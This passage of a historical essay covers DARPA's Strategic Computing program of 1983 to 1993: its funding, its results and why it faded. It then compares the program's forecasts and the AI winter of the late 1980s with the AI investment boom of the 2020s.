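Roland and Shiman began their history under contract to DARPA and finished it after the funding ended. They found that DARPA's own leaders did not believe Japan was a threat. Kahn and his boss, Robert Cooper, visited Japan and came back convinced that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper later admitted that he "unabashedly" used Japan as a threat in private talks with members of Congress. The tactic worked, and one senior House staff member even suggested giving DARPA more than the $50 million it had requested for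 the first year. President Reagan signed the funding into law in December 1983.

Kahn and Cooper disagreed on what the money was for. Kahn wanted to build up a broad "technology base" in chips, parallel computers and AI, all of which he thought were ripe for rapid progress. He expected useful applications to follow but refused to predict which ones or when. He compared demands for such predictions to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find. Cooper thought Congress would never pay hundreds of millions of dollars for such an open-ended program, so he wanted military products and dates for them.

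Cooper mostly got his way. While Kahn was in the hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA, rewrite the plan. It now promised a driverless vehicle for the army, a "pilot's associate" to help fighter pilots, and a battle management system for the navy. In Kahn's version, better chips would lead to faster computers, then better AI, then new applications. The new version started with the applications, which determined what everyone else had to invent.

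Both approaches are reasonable ways to run research, but the plan combined them and started everything at once, so the companies building the applications needed technology that did not exist yet. For instance, MIT signed its contract for computer vision research in August 1985, after the first demonstration of the driverless vehicle, which used off-the-shelf parts.

Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's best-known computer of the 1960s, was one of several early critics. In a review for the Defense Department, he complained that the plan emphasized "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able".

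### Results

Speech recognition did well. In January 1986 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognize 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it could recognize 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, though it took ten times as long as the speaker. Two years later a system called Sphinx was 94 percent accurate and nearly kept up with the speaker.

The navy's planning system was the most useful of the original applications. At Pearl Harbor, an expert system monitored the readiness of the Pacific Fleet's ships and helped assign them to missions. By 1987 it took ninety minutes to do work that usually took the staff fifteen hours. Officers tried out each version and asked for changes, so the developers learned what the fleet needed, which was help that ICOT never had with its applications.

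The driverless vehicle had no such customer. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built it as a tall fiberglass box on eight wheels, with a video camera to find the road. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace. By November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometers an hour and could steer around plastic trash cans.

But detecting the road was much harder than expected. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the asphalt caused errors in the vehicle's vision system. Researchers at the University of Maryland wrote one program that worked only on flat ground, another that handled hills but not curves, and a third that handled curves but ran too slowly.

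DARPA also kept adding public demonstrations. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques just to get through them. The army showed little interest, and one officer pointed out that a huge, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988. Carnegie Mellon continued with its own vehicles, one of which later reached 62 miles an hour on the highway using neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted.

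The pilot's associate came closer. Lockheed gave a very successful demonstration in March 1988, but DARPA then told the air force to aim for something it could deploy soon. The engineers chose safer technology, and an air force scientist on the project considered the final 1992 version a failure.

The biggest disappointment was the general-purpose expert system. DARPA wanted a single program that could take in any specialist's knowledge and serve all the applications. It hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, the two companies Feigenbaum had co-founded. Teknowledge delivered its program late and without much of what it had promised. IntelliCorp's researchers built useful pieces, such as a way to reason about hypothetical situations, but did not get them to work together. Both companies went back to custom work, and the teams building the applications had to develop their own expert systems.

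### How the program ended

People often describe the end of Strategic Computing as a single cancellation in the AI winter. In fact it faded over about seven years, and its best year for funding came after the first cuts. Roland and Shiman give these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 |
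| 1988 | 150 | 132 |
| 1990 | 150 | under 100 |

(The 1986 figure leaves out $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing center at Syracuse University.)

General budget cuts were the program's first setback. In December 1985 a new law required automatic cuts to balance the federal budget. Reagan exempted military pay and missile defense, so the rest of the Defense Department lost more. Within Strategic Computing, the cuts fell most heavily on parallel computers. Their 1986 budget fell during the year from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, and their 1987 budget was $20.7 million. The AI budget for 1986 fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and it rose to $22.9 million in 1987.

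Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the fall of 1987. Schwartz thought that a small agency should behave like a surfer and ride technologies that were already advancing, not swim against the current. He believed AI was possible in principle but lacked the necessary ideas, and he compared pursuing it to rowing to the moon. His office's total budget for AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

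While cutting other AI work, Schwartz gave more money to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, both of which were making progress. The cuts did not last long, because his successor, Barry Boehm, restored the AI funding after leading researchers visited to plead for it. Schwartz's larger effect was to shift DARPA's ambitions from AI to parallel computers, which he thought were the technology DARPA should back.

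That suited Squires, DARPA's head of parallel computing, who wanted a teraflops machine. Scientists wanted faster machines too. In 1983 only three American universities owned a supercomputer, and a White House committee had set up panels to study the problem, one of them under Kahn. Squires helped write the strategy that came out of this work in 1987. It proposed $1.74 billion over five years for parallel computers, software, networks and training. The computers would work on "grand challenges" such as predicting the weather, and AI was not part of the plan.

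Fear of Japan helped sell this program as well, since Japanese companies had taken over the market for memory chips and seemed likely to do the same with supercomputers. The first Bush administration resisted for a while because it disliked government interference in the market, but the High Performance Computing Act became law on December 9, 1991. By then Squires had been running parallel computers, chips and networks as a separate program for more than a year. Strategic Computing was left with mainly AI and a few small applications.

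DARPA never announced that it had given up on Strategic Computing. It published no annual reports on the program after 1988. Squires drafted a plan for a second phase in 1989, but the agency did not release it. The program ended on June 30, 1993, a month after GAO's critical audit, having cost a total of $1,000,417,775.68. DARPA dismissed Squires that August.

### Parts without a system

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". Cooper had managed space projects at NASA, and they think he was right that engineers can plan a project like the Apollo moon landings, because they already have most of the parts or know how to make them. But nobody could schedule the assembly of parts that researchers had yet to invent. Unstable management made this worse, as the computing office had four permanent heads in eight years and DARPA went through at least eight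 schemes for running the program.

This explains why DARPA did not get its intelligent machine, but the Japanese case suggests that better connections between the parts would not have been enough. ICOT had one laboratory, one language and one research director, and its parts fit together, but hardly anyone outside the project used the resulting system. Even with perfect coordination, Strategic Computing's vehicle would not have reliably detected the road.

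Strategic Computing's defenders say that its parts were worth the money on their own. Their best example is DART, an expert system that helped the military plan transport. In 1990 it helped move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf, and people involved said that its contribution to the Gulf War justified everything the program had spent on AI. AI research received only about a fifth of the program's funding in 1986 and 1987, however, and Roland and Shiman give no calculation to support the claim. They do think DARPA probably spent the money at least as well as most government research programs do. DART and the navy's planning system support that view, because both did a specific job for people who wanted it done, and neither depended on the success of the rest of the program.

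## How the forecasts turned out, and comparisons with the boom of the 2020s

DARPA gave numbers and dates for many of its Strategic Computing forecasts, so they are easier to check than most. Computers became roughly as fast as it predicted, but it was mostly wrong about what they would be able to do.

### Computing speed

Roland and Shiman list three speed targets for signal processors, the computers that would handle data from cameras, radar and microphones. Other kinds of computer reached the first two speeds early and the third one late. (A megaflops is a million floating-point operations per second.)

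| Speed | Target | Reached | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megaflops | 1987 | 1976 | Cray-1 supercomputer (160 megaflops at its peak) |
| 1 gigaflops | 1989 | 1987 or earlier | CM-2 (2.5 gigaflops) |
| 1 teraflops | 1992 | December 1996 | ASCI Red, built by Intel |

The first two targets were harder than the table suggests, because DARPA wanted some vehicles to carry computers, and the Cray-1 and the CM-2 were far too big for that. In its published plan of October 1983, DARPA wanted these computers to take up a few cubic feet, use no more than a kilowatt and perform ten billion operations per second.

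The third target was never realistic. DARPA allowed two years for the tenfold step from 100 megaflops to a gigaflops, but only three years for the thousandfold step to a teraflops. The 400-fold step from the CM-2's speed to a teraflops took nearly ten years. In June 1993 the fastest computer in the world, the CM-5 at Los Alamos, ran at 6 percent of a teraflops. CESDIS's *The Proceedings of The Petaflops Frontier Workshop* (1995) still describes the teraflops as a goal of the federal program. Even so, four years is a small error for a forecast made in 1983.

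### Machine intelligence

Kahn estimated that intelligent software would need about a thousand times more computing power to run in real time. An example in DARPA's plan gives a similar figure. A university robot that steered itself down corridors needed 15 minutes (900 seconds) of computing to analyze the scene again after every meter. A person walks a meter in about 0.7 seconds, so the robot's computer would have had to be about 1,300 times faster (900 ÷ 0.7) to match that pace.

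That was for an easy indoor task. DARPA thought a vehicle driving across country would need a trillion operations per second and a millionfold improvement. Roland and Shiman also cite an estimate that the human brain performs 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, 50 billion times the capacity of a computer at the end of the 1970s. Everyone agreed that computers were too slow, but estimates of the speedup needed differed by a factor of 50 million.

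The thousandfold gain took about a decade. In June 1994 the fastest machine on the TOP500 list was some 900 times as fast as the Cray-1, but no one had built an intelligent machine. Japan's Fifth Generation project had already made logical inference 10,000 times faster, but found no one outside the project who wanted to use the result. Kahn may have been right that intelligent machines needed at least a thousand times more computing power, but that much was clearly not enough.

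DARPA met some of its dated goals for particular abilities and missed others. It wanted a system by 1988 that could recognize sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, and Carnegie Mellon had a slow one in 1987. Roland and Shiman judge that the work on speech and natural language met or exceeded the plan. A computer was also supposed to recognize landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain by 1990 and carry out reconnaissance in a changing scene by 1992, but DARPA's driverless vehicle never got that far. The plan also called for expert systems with 30,000 rules that could take in knowledge directly from specialists and text. Vision and expert systems, which had looked like the most promising technologies in 1983, were the biggest disappointments.

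The methods that worked learned from data. Carnegie Mellon's speech system learned statistical patterns from recordings, and the university's most successful road vehicle used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Strategic Computing had relied mainly on knowledge that people wrote down by hand.

### Was Hillis wrong or early?

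In *The Connection Machine*, Hillis (1981) proposed a machine of perhaps a million small processors to work on knowledge stored in semantic networks. Soon afterward, in *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics*, he thought a medium-sized machine with a million processors was already possible, but the CM-1 had 65,536. He also hoped that with enough processors and the right software, such a machine would think.

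Some later developments support his view. Today's AI runs on chips with thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to different data, as the Connection Machine's processors did. In remarks transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2024), Hillis points out that Google uses parallel searches of semantic networks as well as neural networks. Hillis later founded Metaweb, a semantic-network company whose chief technology officer went on to run AI research and then search at Google. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern similarly suggests that many of DARPA's goals were premature.

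The arithmetic shows how unripe it was. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a threshold that leading models have passed. At 10 gigaflops, four times the speed of the CM-2, that much training would take

10^25 ÷ 10^10 = 10^15 seconds ≈ 32 million years.

More money would not have solved this. In 1995 CESDIS estimated that a petaflops, or a thousand teraflops, was more than the combined power of all the computers in the United States. Even at that speed, the same training would have taken over 300 years.

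Calling Hillis "early" is too generous, because he was not trying to train anything. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying numbers with fractional parts, which was the CM-1's weak point. The CM-2, which had floating-point units, was closer to today's AI hardware than the CM-1, even though Hillis had designed the CM-1 for AI.

Another project, Cyc, tested the idea that enough hand-written knowledge would produce intelligence. Doug Lenat started it in the early 1980s as a giant semantic network of everyday facts. He thought it would take about 2,000 person-years to write down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. According to Communications of the ACM, Lenat got more than $500 million from an industry consortium, and Cyc now has 30 million rules, but nobody managed to make them into a single consistent body of knowledge. Cyc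 never became the system Lenat had in mind, and faster hardware would not have changed that.

Others in AI made the same mistake as Hillis. Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, and Patrick Winston of MIT never mentioned them in his standard text. Marvin Minsky, who helped found Thinking Machines, had co-written a book in 1969 about the limits of the simple networks of the time, after which most researchers abandoned them. Hillis was early about the hardware but wrong about what to run on it, and even with a modern machine in 1986, he would presumably have used it for semantic networks.

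### McDermott's worst case

Drew McDermott's 1984 warning about an AI winter, given on a panel at the field's annual conference, was more specific than people usually remember. He described a worst case for five years ahead and said he thought even a milder version was unlikely. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the full discussion.

McDermott first imagined Strategic Computing collapsing "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". DARPA's vehicle did drive, though slowly, before the agency canceled it in 1988, but the program as a whole received more money that year than in 1987 and lasted until 1993. He also imagined the Fifth Generation project failing and the Japanese government immediately abandoning computing. The project failed commercially, but the government kept it going for its full eleven years.

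The worst-case forecast was that every startup would fail. The Lisp machine companies did fail, although Symbolics lasted until 1993. The expert-system companies lasted longer. According to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), a conference paper comparing the expert-systems boom with the present one, Carnegie Group was bought in 1998 and Inference in 1999, Teknowledge closed some time between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

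McDermott also feared that Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other large companies would lose interest. Texas Instruments did drop its Lisp machine in 1991. But a conference only for AI applications already in use began in 1989. By Senator's count, it had 30 papers that year, 16 in 1993 and 18 in 1996. Corporate interest seems to have fallen by about half and then leveled off.

The final prediction was that nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and that researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. The loss of funding was greatly exaggerated, since DARPA soon restored the AI money it had cut, and AI funding and publications kept rising in South Korea. Researchers did rename their projects, though, and Senator recalls proposals that used terms such as "decision support" and "optimization" to avoid mentioning AI.

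McDermott correctly predicted a decline and identified which projects were in trouble, but by 1989 only the Lisp machine business was close to the ruin he described. Communications of the ACM gives him too much credit when it says that by the end of the decade the disaster was taking place "just as described".

The other panelists did about as well. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly expected a shakeout among the makers of AI machines and expert systems. He also expected the government to sustain and probably increase its funding, a forecast that held only until 1988. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State predicted an "AI dusk", in which useful techniques would separate from AI and the researchers would go back to research. Senator describes much the same outcome, with rule-based processing becoming an ordinary feature of databases from Oracle and other companies.

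Roger Schank of Yale feared that companies were staffing AI groups with people who had only read a book about it, and that the companies' disappointed presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense. The companies did struggle to find the skills they needed, but DARPA's cuts came from a budget law and from Schwartz's doubts about AI. Schank admitted that ten years earlier he had expected to solve his research problems within a decade, and said that he might not solve them in fifty years. He was trying to get computers to understand language. They now do this well, about forty years after he spoke, which is much later than he first expected and somewhat sooner than his later estimate.

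### One winter or two?

People often present the bust of the late 1980s as part of a regular cycle. Senator gives the usual dates for two AI winters, the first from the mid-1970s to 1980 and the second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Thomas Haigh, the historian who wrote the column in Communications of the ACM, thinks only the second winter happened and that it lasted two decades.

Roland and Shiman provide some evidence against Haigh's claim that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, demanded practical results from AI researchers and drastically cut funding for speech research. Over the decade, the share of the computing office's budget that went to basic research fell from about 60 percent to about 40 percent. These changes hurt the laboratories that depended on DARPA. But Haigh shows that discussion of AI kept growing throughout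 the 1970s, and he found seven new AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977. If a winter requires both money and public interest to fall sharply, there was no AI winter in the 1970s.

Haigh's two-decade slump is less certain. His evidence is partly how often books mention AI and the fact that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, between 1995 and 2010. Both measure the standing of the name "AI", and Haigh himself says that work on neural networks continued under other labels, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, in the middle of the supposed slump.

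Neither set of dates supports a regular cycle of AI winters. On the usual dates, the two winters began about 14 years apart. A cycle of that length would have brought new winters around 2002 and 2016, but by 2016 a boom in neural networks was well under way. On Haigh's dates there has been only one bust, so there is no interval between busts to measure. The history of the 1980s therefore cannot show that another bust is due, though it can show how an AI boom might end.

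### The boom of the 2020s

The current boom is far larger. Senator puts investment in AI at about $1 billion in 1985 (roughly $3 billion in today's money) and corporate AI investment at more than $252 billion in 2024. The main AI conference had one paper with large language models in its title in 2022 and 264 in 2025. In the early 1980s, the conference never had more than a couple of dozen papers on expert-system applications.

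As in the 1980s, companies are making long commitments on the assumption that demand will keep growing. Symbolics and Thinking Machines signed ten-year leases, while today's companies are committing to data centers, increasingly paid for with debt. The Bank of England has warned that the share prices of AI companies look stretched and could fall sharply. A bust today could do much wider damage than the failure of Thinking Machines, which hurt its landlord and its investors.

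Sales of AI chips also depend on a narrow group of customers, as sales of Connection Machines did when DARPA was helping to place them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gets most of its revenue from data centers. But Nvidia does not have the problem that ruined Symbolics, because it can spread the cost of each new design over enormous sales, as ordinary chipmakers did in the 1980s. Senator notes that AI hardware in the 1980s came in small numbers and went mainly to research laboratories, while today's comes from some of the richest companies in the world.

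Optimists can point out that OpenAI alone takes in many times what the whole AI industry earned in 1990, even after adjusting for inflation, and skeptics can point out that it spends more than it earns. Thinking Machines also lost money in the two years before it went bankrupt, and its investors no longer expected it to keep growing. OpenAI can survive its losses for as long as investors expect its growth to continue.

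The strongest argument against a repeat of the 1980s is that the technology works for far more people. Expert systems needed specialists to build and maintain them, and each handled a narrow task. More than a billion people now use AI, most of them without any training. Senator cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Companies that bought expert-system software had a similar experience. But the finding dates from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

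The evidence of what AI can do is also better now than it was then. One of the most famous demonstrations of symbolic AI was SHRDLU, a 1971 program that answered questions about a table of toy blocks. Its creator, Terry Winograd, later said that he had carefully scripted the published dialogue and that the program never worked reliably. AI systems have now solved some open problems in mathematics, and nobody can script a proof the same way, because mathematicians, and often computers, can check every step.

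Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology falls short and the money disappears, as with expert systems. In "realism", people learn what the technology is good for and the boom slowly deflates. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He hopes for a careful, gradual path but does not rule out an explosion. Even an explosion would not guarantee that the companies could repay their debts. Many of the companies that had bet on the internet went bankrupt in a crash before it transformed the world.
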